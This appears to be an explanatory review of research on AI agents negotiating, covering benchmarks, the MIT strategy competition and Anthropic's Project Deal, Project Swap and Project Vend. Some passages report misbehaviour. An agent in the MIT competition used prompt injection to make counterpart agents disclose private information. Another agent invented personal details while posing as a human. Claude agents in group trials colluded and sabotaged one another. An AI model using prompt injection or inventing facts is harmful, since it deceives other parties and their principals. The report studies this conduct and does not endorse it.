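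Models trained on similar data can still differ in the rest of their training. Even the LOLA agents, which used the same algorithm in the same game, settled on different outcomes. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's language models offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less and demanded more.

Even identical agents can clash if each thinks only about its own role. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss the idea that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the copy will probably make the same choice. In the concert game, two copies go to different concerts if each follows the rule "I go to the concert I prefer", but they meet at Bach if the rule is "we go where the total is highest". Copies therefore benefit from their similarity only if the rule they share considers the outcome for both.

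The principals can undo even this advantage through their instructions. If A's company tells its agent to seek the highest total gain and B's company tells its agent to seek equal gains, two copies of the same model that faithfully follow these instructions will together claim 12.67 of the ten units.

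## How well do current AI agents negotiate?

An agent may bargain as well as anyone could and still miss a deal because of private information, a rival's commitment or conflicting fairness rules. A poor result is therefore weak evidence of poor bargaining unless there is a standard to judge it by. In the controlled studies of 2025 and 2026, researchers compared agents with an ideal player, a game-theoretic equilibrium, human preferences and one another, and each comparison exposed different weaknesses.

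Earlier work is now mainly of historical interest. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues trained programs to haggle over bundles of items, and in 2018 He and colleagues trained programs to haggle over second-hand goods. In 2024 Bianchi and colleagues released NegotiationArena, in which general-purpose language models bargained in several kinds of scenario. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, NegotiationArena showed that models used much the same tactics whatever the situation.

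Such tests were hard to interpret. In free conversation it is often unclear whether a price is an offer or a remark, so most recent studies make agents submit offers separately from their messages. And when two language models bargain with each other, either could have caused a bad outcome.

### A counterpart with known secrets

Zhang and colleagues removed that ambiguity in *TERMS-Bench* by making the other side a program. At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), all hidden from the agent. A formula sets the chance that the program accepts each of the agent's offers. The chance is higher if the offer is good for the program, if its urgency is higher and if the deadline is close. If the program doesn't accept, it usually makes a counter-offer that moves part of the way towards its limit. A language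 model then puts the decision into words but cannot change it.

Because the researchers know all the program's rules, they can calculate how much an ideal player would earn against it. The best agents, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, earned about 77% and 76% of that amount. The table shows seven of the 13 agents and a simple rule that, with each offer, concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit. Missed deals count as zero in the surplus column.

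| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Surplus captured | Error in beliefs | Negotiations with a serious rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 0.271 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
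| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Simple 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | – | 0% |

Two agents can earn about the same in different ways. GLM-5.1 missed nearly 5% of the feasible deals but took 72% of the surplus in the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 closed almost all of the feasible deals and took 70% of the surplus in them. GPT-4o-mini did badly on both measures and captured half as much surplus as the simple rule.

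In some versions of the counterpart program, the friendliness or pressure in its messages reflects its stance, while in matching versions the tone reveals nothing. All 13 agents captured less surplus when the messages were informative. An ideal player would never do worse with informative messages, because it could ignore any it had no use for. The drop ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine agents it was too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents conceding too much to friendly counterparts and coping badly with pressure. If so, a real counterpart could gain an advantage just by choosing its tone.

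Each agent also had to state what it believed about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. For every frontier model, the error in these beliefs stayed level or grew over ten rounds, even though the accumulating offers should have reduced it, mostly because the agents misjudged stance. Accurate beliefs also didn't guarantee a good result. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but a middling share of the surplus, while Gemini-3.1-Pro had the least accurate and came fifth of 13. The agents kept broadly the same bargaining style against every version of the program, which suggests that they adapted little to what they learned.

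To test whether the agents' beliefs were holding them back, the researchers reran some negotiations, first giving the agents the beliefs that correct reasoning from the evidence would produce, and then the counterpart's true characteristics. Correct beliefs closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the ideal player, whereas knowing the true characteristics closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini barely benefited from either. Even when it knew the true characteristics, 98% of its gap remained, so its main problem was turning knowledge into good offers. Opus 4.7's shortfall is harder to call a failure, because real negotiators can't see the other side's limit.

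Seven agents committed no serious rule violations, such as going beyond their own limit or making an invalid move. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, with violations in about 2% of negotiations. GPT-4o-mini was one of the seven, so an agent can follow its rules and still bargain very badly.

Keeping to a limit is harder when the agent has to work out what a deal is worth. In an extension of the benchmark, agents played merchants whose profit depended on resale value, delivery costs and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of these negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios, compared with $48,776 for the best simple rule, but missed 29% of the possible profit.

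The ranking of agents stayed nearly the same when the researchers replaced their invented prices with Amazon price histories. A bigger doubt is that the program walks away only when the current offer is worse than its limit, never because of a rude message. Real counterparts sometimes leave over rudeness, so the benchmark may overrate tough agents.

### A supply contract and an equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity of a product and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The study compares nine models with the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a standard from game theory that extends the Nash equilibrium to games that parties play in turns with private information. In this equilibrium, each side makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs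 correctly as it watches the other side.

In this equilibrium, the parties agree in the first round if the buyer moves first. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts the opening offer, and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds, and the delay cut the surplus they realised from 95.4% to 66.2%.

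| | Agreed | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

Stronger models created more value but took longer, so their advantage disappeared once delay was penalized. Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, needed 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8% of the surplus, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, needed 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

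In this experiment, each round of delay reduced a party's gain by between 10% and 60%, depending on the condition. At 60%, a party that waits two rounds keeps only 16% of its gain. A real firm would rarely lose so much, because two agents can exchange three offers in seconds. The agents knew how much they would lose by waiting but responded only weakly. They averaged 3.39 rounds when both sides lost 10% a round, and 2.63 when the buyer lost 60%.

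Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, which is halfway between the quantities that suit high-demand and low-demand buyers, so it suited neither. The study treats this as a cause of the delay, but it can't be the main one, because talks took just as long when the buyer opened. High-demand buyers sometimes pretended that demand was low to get a better price, as the theory predicts. But they did this least when they were impatient, although in equilibrium impatient buyers should do it most.

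Strong and weak models differed most in how often one side signed a contract on which it expected to lose money. This happened in 36.2% of negotiations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, compared with 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only models in the study that don't reason step by step before they answer, but they are also the oldest, so either could explain the difference.

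In 79% of the bad contracts, the buyer paid more than the goods' expected revenue, which it had to calculate from uncertain demand. Yet GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit in the basic version of Zhang and colleagues' test, where its instructions gave the limit as a number. It therefore probably has more trouble working out what a contract is worth than sticking to a limit it knows. Ordinary software can guard against this fairly easily by checking the expected profit before an agent accepts.

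The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. A patient party should get more because it loses less by waiting. When the buyer was the impatient one, its equilibrium share was about 13% of the surplus, but language-model buyers got 40.2%. When the seller was impatient, buyers got 70.9% instead of about 91%. This tendency helps an agent's principal when the principal's bargaining position is weak, but costs the principal money when that position is strong.

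Testing a model only against itself can be misleading. When both sides were copies of Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91% of the surplus, which could mean that the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller. Against flagship models from OpenAI and Google, it took a respectable share of about 60% as a buyer but only 27% as a seller.

### Hard bargainers and soft opponents

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* began with a tournament of five models from 2025. Each bargained as buyer and as seller with every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the items, no price could benefit both sides.

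OpenAI's o3 came first in both roles. As a seller it opened at three times its limit on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded quickly. It captured 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer, and it closed more deals than any other model in either role. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and got the smallest share of the surplus, 24%. It also closed the fewest deals, 86%, so in this tournament the most accommodating buyer got worse prices without reaching more agreements. Five models are too few to be sure that bargaining style caused the difference.

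When no worthwhile deal existed, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its limit in 11.5% of negotiations and got Gemini-2.5-Flash to do so in 9.5%. These two sellers almost never made this mistake against other buyers. Agents that almost always kept to their limits against Zhang and colleagues' program may therefore fail to do so against a more persuasive opponent.

### Training an agent to hold out, then to close

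The same study then tried to teach bargaining to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the first stage they learned to imitate transcripts in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with itself. In the second they learned by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. A model played the same negotiation eight times against GPT-4.1, and the training strengthened whatever it had done in the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. The score was

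*R* = ½*F* + ½*E* + ½*C* + *U*.

*F* is the fraction of the model's messages that contain a properly formatted command, and *E* is the fraction of those commands that run. *C* falls if the model accepts a worse offer than one it rejected earlier, or proposes terms worse than those the other side has already refused. *U* is the model's share of the surplus if there is a deal and 0 if there isn't.

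Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points in every condition. It helped most where the untrained model was weakest. On the items the buyer valued least, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini, which was not used in training, rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. But imitation also made most of the models walk away more often. The 14B seller's closing rate on feasible deals with GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%.

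Multiplying each agent's deal rate by its share gives a rough estimate of its earnings. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's earnings rose from 12% of the available surplus to 28% because it closed more deals and got better terms. Even if the 14B seller's share rose by the full 40 points, its earnings went from 38% to at most 39%.

Reinforcement learning then undid most of these changes. The 14B seller closed 99.0% of its deals again, but its share fell to 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had before training. The 8B buyer's share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% with imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning.

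The study attributes the reversal to the reward, which gives *U* = 0 both for walking away and for accepting a loss. A seller whose limit is 40 scores zero whether it refuses or accepts an offer of 35, so when in doubt it may as well accept. The 8B seller's results fit this explanation. When no good deal with o3-mini existed, it accepted a bad one in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's rate, however, stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

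This explanation works less well for the 8B buyer. Even if it had closed every deal after reinforcement learning, it would have earned about 20% of the surplus, less than the 28% it earned after imitation. The reward for surplus therefore favoured the behaviour that reinforcement learning removed. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the points for format and consistency. The study proposes an explicit penalty for deals beyond the limit and a wider range of training opponents, but neither change would obviously solve the 8B buyer's problem.

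### Feedback based on human preferences

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked what people regard as good bargaining. They showed 180 participants pairs of negotiations by language-model buyers and asked which was better. From the answers they derived a score for buyers:

MERIT = 1.01 · CS + 0.88 · NP + 1.10 · AR.

CS is the buyer's share of the surplus. NP is the reduction from the seller's first demand, as a fraction of the gap between that demand and the seller's cost. AR measures how closely the item resembles the one the buyer wanted. Suppose a seller whose cost is 40 first asks 90 for the bicycle, and a buyer who would pay up to 70 gets it for 55. Then CS is 15/30, NP is 35/50 and AR is 1, for a score of about 2.2 out of 3. This score predicted the participants' choices better than profit did, reaching 0.80 compared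 with 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The researchers used the score in two ways, the simpler of which was to explain it in the buyer's instructions. A buyer would then estimate the seller's cost from its concessions and work out what each possible price would score, instead of planning to feign disinterest. With six recent models bargaining against DeepSeek-V3.2, the average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product for sale and from 1.54 to 1.79 with several, and average deal rates did not fall.

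The second method trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate the negotiations that participants had preferred. With several products, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65% to 93%, but with one product its score hardly improved and still rounded to 1.33. The study didn't use reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether using its score as the reward would have avoided the trade-off in the bilateral-trade experiment.

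Some of the improvement comes from using the same score for both feedback and testing. The score is also an odd measure of competence because it depends on the seller's opening price. If the seller had opened at 140 instead of 90, a final price of 55 would have scored 2.4, although the buyer paid the same amount. Buying the bicycle for 70, which brings the buyer no gain, still scores about 1.5. With one product for sale, a rigid schedule that raises the bid from half the budget to all of it beat the feedback method for two of the six recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, even though it closed far fewer deals.

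### A competition between written strategies

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro of MIT and colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries in February 2025 to write negotiating strategies in plain language, then had the same underlying model act on each one. Participants could practise on the sale of a used lamp before entering their agents in the tournament, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In the tournament, the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and terms of employment.

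The researchers had a language model rate each strategy from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warmth was associated with better outcomes on every main measure, including the value the two sides created together, and dominance was associated with claiming more value. In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of the negotiations, dominant agents earned more points in the deals they reached, but those deals created less joint value. Dominant agents also typically had long conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

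MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate this. The instructions for "The Art of the Deal" were to win by ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it claimed little value. The instructions for "Therapist 2.0" were to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to extract value, and it did well at both. A friendly manner is therefore compatible with hard bargaining over price, and o3's success with high opening prices need not contradict the finding about warmth.

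The overall winner, "NegoMate", succeeded largely because it prepared. Before each negotiation it worked through its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and it kept this analysis hidden from the other side. The agent with the best combined results in the earlier data followed the same approach. It reached a deal 81% of the time, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and in the 93rd for claiming it, and left its counterparts unusually satisfied.

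The agent that claimed the most value succeeded through manipulation. It used prompt injection, writing text that another AI agent mistakes for a legitimate instruction, to get counterparts to disclose private information about their bargaining positions. A human negotiator would probably have noticed. The agent ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction and did not win the overall prize, because the ranking included those ratings. In a single real transaction, the user of such an agent might not care how satisfied the counterpart was. Skill in making offers doesn't make up for an agent's inability to keep its reservation value secret.

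These results are correlations. People who write warm instructions may also write better ones in other respects, and every agent ran on the same model, which may have given in too easily. Zhang and colleagues found that later models also conceded too much to friendly messages, so part of the benefit of warmth may come from a flaw in the other side's agent and could shrink as agents improve. Walsh also reports that, according to Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

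### People, newer models and real principals

None of these five studies had people negotiate under the same conditions as the agents, and Oh and colleagues' participants only judged transcripts. People might therefore fall further short of an ideal player than the agents do. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared people with language models in bargaining games with several players and found that they did about equally well overall. Bayesian agents built by the researchers captured the most surplus, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

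The results are also ageing quickly. The newest models in the five studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Newer models don't always bargain better, though. In *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-5.5 captured 61% of the surplus, up from 53% for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 captured 66%, down from 69% for Opus 4.6.

Most of the evidence concerns a single negotiation between two strangers, usually over price alone. An agent that pushes a supplier to its lowest price once may do worse over ten years of dealing with the same firm. The agents in these studies also had exact instructions about what to seek, which a real principal may not provide.

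## What happens when AI agents bargain for real people?

People rarely give an agent exact instructions. They may not know what their old bicycle is worth, or how much they would enjoy a book they haven't read. The agent therefore has to both find out what the person wants and bargain for it, and it can fail at either. Anthropic ran two experiments on its own employees that help distinguish these two failures. *Project Deal*, run in December 2025, gave the same people stronger or weaker agents without changing their instructions. *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, checked how well the agents knew the tastes of the people they represented.

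### The same people in four markets

The 69 volunteers in *Project Deal* worked in one San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes. The agents then traded for a week, with software giving them turns in random order. Most laboratory tests pair a buyer with a seller, but these agents also had to find someone to bargain with. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

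Those figures come from the market whose deals the employees carried out. Anthropic also ran three parallel copies with the same people, belongings and instructions. In the real market and one copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants could watch two of the markets, but they did not learn which one was real or how the markets differed until they had answered a survey.

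Random assignment matters because in an ordinary market the people with the best agents would probably also have more money and better things to sell. Comparing each person's results across two markets, one with each agent, makes the test more precise. Suppose one participant owns popular things and makes 8 deals with Haiku and 10 with Opus, while another owns dull things and makes 1 and 3. If we saw only the first participant with Opus and the second with Haiku, Opus would seem to add nine deals. With the opposite assignment, it would seem to reduce deals by five. Comparing each participant's own results shows the correct difference, which is two more deals with Opus.

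Since the principal and the written instructions don't change, a difference in results must come from the model or from chance. Bargaining skill may not explain all of the model's effect, because a weaker model might also misread what its principal wants. Such misreading is a minor concern for prices, since nearly every seller would rather have more money. But one participant told Claude that it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that haggled another three dollars out of this person's coworkers would have served its principal worse, even though it would have scored better in the experiment.

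### What the stronger model was worth

The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference that Opus made. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this figure is below 5%.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
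| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

Two extra deals is a large difference, since the average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4, counting both parties to each deal. That doesn't mean a market full of strong agents would produce more trade. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 196 each, and the real one, where everyone had Opus, was slightly below that average. In the mixed markets, Opus agents may have won some of their extra deals by getting to them before a Haiku agent did. But one market's total is too noisy to show whether stronger agents increase trade overall.

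The price estimates compare what the same item sold for in different markets, which was possible for 161 items, so differences between items can't explain the results. Opus was worth $2.68 to a seller and $2.45 to a buyer, each more than a fifth of the $12 median price. The mean price of $20.05 is probably a better basis for comparison, because a few expensive items pull up both the mean and the estimated differences. The advantage was 13% of the mean price for a seller and 12% for a buyer.

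A lab-grown ruby, one of the items with a large price gap, sold for $65 through an Opus agent and $35 through a Haiku agent. The Opus agent asked $60, and several interested agents bid the price up. The Haiku agent asked $40, and a buyer talked it down. The difference in asking prices accounted for $20 of the $30 gap. The folding bicycle that one Opus agent sold to another for $65 went to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent was selling it.

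These price estimates are less certain than the count of deals. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the deals, and it points out that Opus might have found better opportunities. A seller's agent that seeks out the most eager buyer gets a higher price without haggling any better. This also benefits the seller, so it is a form of competence, but a different one from holding firm on price. In a narrower comparison of the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

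Comparing average prices without matching the items exaggerates the effect of the buyer's model. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect found in the matched comparison, probably in part because the two groups bought different things.

If both sides have Opus, the seller's advantage of $2.68 and the buyer's of $2.45 almost cancel, so the price should be only about 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. Each side therefore has a reason to want the stronger model, even though neither gets a much better price when both have it.

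### A disadvantage that people didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results in the four markets from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

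The participants saw their results from all four markets, so they were better placed to notice a problem than ordinary customers, who normally see only one. If the ruby's owner would have accepted $20, a sale at $35 looks like a gain of $15, and the owner can't tell from the transaction that another agent would have got $65.

Anthropic takes the survey to mean that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, but some may have noticed and not cared. A person who got the snowboard they wanted may rank that result first even if it cost a few dollars more. The survey was also small. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant, so a moderate preference could easily have gone undetected. The satisfaction estimate is so imprecise that the real benefit could be more than half a point on the seven-point scale.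 The nearly identical fairness ratings are the best evidence that people didn't notice the price differences.

If people also fail to notice these losses in ordinary markets, competition will do little to correct them. People stop using a bad builder when they see a crooked wall, but they would have no similar reason to stop using an agent if they couldn't tell that it regularly paid 12% too much. Anthropic worries that inequality could develop this way without anyone noticing.

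### Asking an agent to be tough

Some participants tried to get better prices by asking for an agent that would bargain aggressively. One wanted an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and decide which people had asked for an aggressive style, then compared their results with everyone else's.

An aggressive style made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers were about as likely to sell an item as other sellers. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. The higher asking prices they gave their agents seem to have helped them, though they may also have owned more valuable things. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance.

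The agents did follow their instructions, but an agent can adopt a style perfectly without gaining anything from it. One participant asked for the manner of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept it up from its first advertisement to its last deal. The same agent revealed its budget before buying the folding bicycle.

In the competition that MIT Sloan describes, by contrast, instructions mattered a great deal. Two differences in setup help explain why. All the agents there ran on the same model, so only instructions and luck could separate winners from losers. The entrants also wrote whole strategies, whereas Anthropic's participants gave a sentence or two of instruction in a short interview. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that the way people prompt their agents affects the results. *Project Deal* therefore gives reason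 to doubt that a casual request for toughness helps much, but little reason to think that careful instructions are useless.

The participants also chose their own styles, so aggressive and friendly principals may have differed in other ways. In Project Swap, Anthropic avoided this problem by rerunning every market dozens of times after the real trading ended, varying the agents' models and instructions itself. *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

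### Five minutes to learn someone's taste

In Project Swap, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to pitch, haggle and trade with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

The employees also ranked ten books by how much each interested them, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents' guesses. Of the 45 possible pairs of books, the agents put 61%, or about 27, in the same order as their principals did, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it still gives an agent limited information about its principal's preferences when trading.

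Suppose two people each hold a book, and each person's agent has a 61% chance of correctly judging which book its principal would prefer. Both agents favor a swap, so they trade. If their errors are independent, the swap suits both people only 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). In another 48% of cases one person ends up with the book they like less, and in the remaining 15% both do. These bad outcomes can occur even if both agents negotiate flawlessly.

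The example makes mistakes look more costly than they usually are, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books that its principal likes about equally. A simple model can allow for this. Assume that people's liking for books and their agents' estimates of it jointly follow a bell curve, and that an agent may take whichever book it thinks best. If it gets a fraction *m* of pairs right, its choice achieves on average

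sin(π(*m* − ½))

of the improvement over a random book that perfect knowledge would bring, with the angle in radians.

| Pairs the agent gets right | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 61% | 34% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% |

On these assumptions, an agent with a 61% match that always got its first choice would still miss two thirds of the possible benefit to its principal. The figures are illustrative, since real tastes may not follow a bell curve and other agents may want the same book. But they fit Anthropic's finding that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented.

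The employees' own rankings make such a diagnosis possible. If an agent gets the book it ranked first, but its principal ranked that book eighth, the agent traded well but misjudged what its principal wanted. Anyone who saw only that the principal was disappointed might have blamed the bargaining. The agent would score low on Sourbut and colleagues' measure of individual alignment, whatever the cause of the mismatch. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that is trying to please its principal but has the wrong idea of how to do so from one that doesn't care. This distinction matters a lot to whoever has to fix the problem, because a longer interview would help only the agent that is trying.

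The same weakness had turned up in *Project Deal*, though nobody measured it there. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he had the snowboard, and negotiating a lower price would not have made the purchase sensible.

Agents sometimes made up details to fill the gaps. During a long negotiation over a day out with an employee's dog, an agent blamed a slow reply on being busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The day out still went ahead, but an agent that invents details about a bicycle's brakes could lose its principal the sale or cause much greater harm.

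### Does skill or knowledge matter more?

In *Project Deal*, differences in competence changed the results even though the goals stayed the same. Project Swap found that agents did more harm by not knowing people's goals than by trading badly. These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. *Project Deal* compared two models that worked from the same interviews, so anything an interview had failed to bring out hurt both models, and most of the damage didn't show up in the comparison. Anthropic also didn't estimate how far even the Opus agents fell short of the best possible trades, whereas Project Swap examined that kind of shortfall directly.

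The goods also matter. Someone selling a ruby wants more money, so an agent that knows the lowest acceptable price knows most of what it needs, and its skill largely decides the result. Someone who wants a good novel has preferences that are hard to put into words, so the agent's knowledge is more likely to be the limit. If a book-trading agent secures 90% of the improvement it is aiming for, a 61% match gets its principal about 30% of the possible improvement. Perfect trading would raise that only to 34%, while a 75% match with the same imperfect trading would raise it to 64%.

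Most purchases depend on both price and personal taste. For example, someone who asks an agent to find a used car may also care about its colour, the size of its boot and whether it smells of cigarettes. The benchmarks leave most of this out because they give the agent an exact value for each outcome. This makes them good for measuring bargaining competence on its own, but it also means they probably overstate how well an agent would serve a buyer who can't supply such values.

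### From colleagues to suppliers

Everyone in both experiments worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents. The people in *Project Deal* had also volunteered, so we can't infer much about the general public from the 46% of people Anthropic asked who said they would pay for such a service. Every agent in *Project Deal* was a version of Claude, so we can't learn from it how Claude would do against another company's model. The stakes were also low.

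The absence of hostile parties is probably the most important limitation. Anthropic didn't set out to make the market competitive, and the colleagues had to face each other at the handover. The agent that announced its $100 budget paid only $65 for the bicycle, but a ruthless seller could have asked for the full $100. Agents in a more hostile market might also use prompt injection to make others disclose their limits, as one did in the MIT competition. Weaker models might lose far more than $2.50 a deal under such conditions, but these experiments don't show whether they would. Anthropic adds that it let agents close deals without anyone's approval for the experiment, not as a recommendation for how people should use them.

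The agents also didn't have to maintain a relationship. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic says it knows very little about how agents behave in complex real-world settings with many agents. Its own trials with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool that takes a request and returns a result. They struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals, and a company's suppliers generally fit that description.

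Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds that the contracts are binding and that no human team could manage so many. Wide use is weak evidence of skilful bargaining, because a company with thousands of small suppliers and nobody with time to call them often wouldn't negotiate at all without an AI agent. The agent could be well worth having even if it got worse terms than a human buyer would.

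Bain & Company's *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement* reports that an AI tool saved a global agricultural company 3% to 5% on a large project. Bain is a consultancy with an interest in such projects, so this claim needs some caution. The tool produced a target price and a script for the negotiation. If the figure is accurate, it is evidence that AI can help people prepare, but it doesn't show how well an agent would negotiate on its own.

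A convincing field test would be designed like *Project Deal*. A company could randomly assign its suppliers to a strong agent, a weak agent or a human buyer, give all three the same instructions, and compare the contracts. It would have to compare more than price, because a 4% saving can come from reducing the supplier's profit or from agreeing on a delivery date that suits both companies, and a procurement report would show the same saving either way.

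## Can good values make an agent a worse bargainer?

Sourbut and colleagues proved that an agent's goals and its skill can vary independently, but the training that gives a model good values may also change how it bargains. A helpful agent might concede too much, and an honest one can't bluff. An agent that wants exactly what its principal wants may be easier to pressure into a worse deal than a stubborn one. The evidence differs a lot across these three claims.

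### A shopkeeper that couldn't refuse a discount

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, told the model to make a profit. The model, which went by Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers over Slack.

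Claudius's shop lost money. Customers talked it into numerous discount codes and into lowering prices it had already quoted, and they got some items free, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, since they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius far too willing to grant customers' requests. If so, Claudius was helping the other side of each sale, when it should have helped the shop's owner by saying no.

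But some of the mistakes don't fit this explanation. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A sale would have pleased the customer and made an $85 profit. Claudius also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without first finding out what they cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools, including a constant view of what each item had cost. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled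 store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

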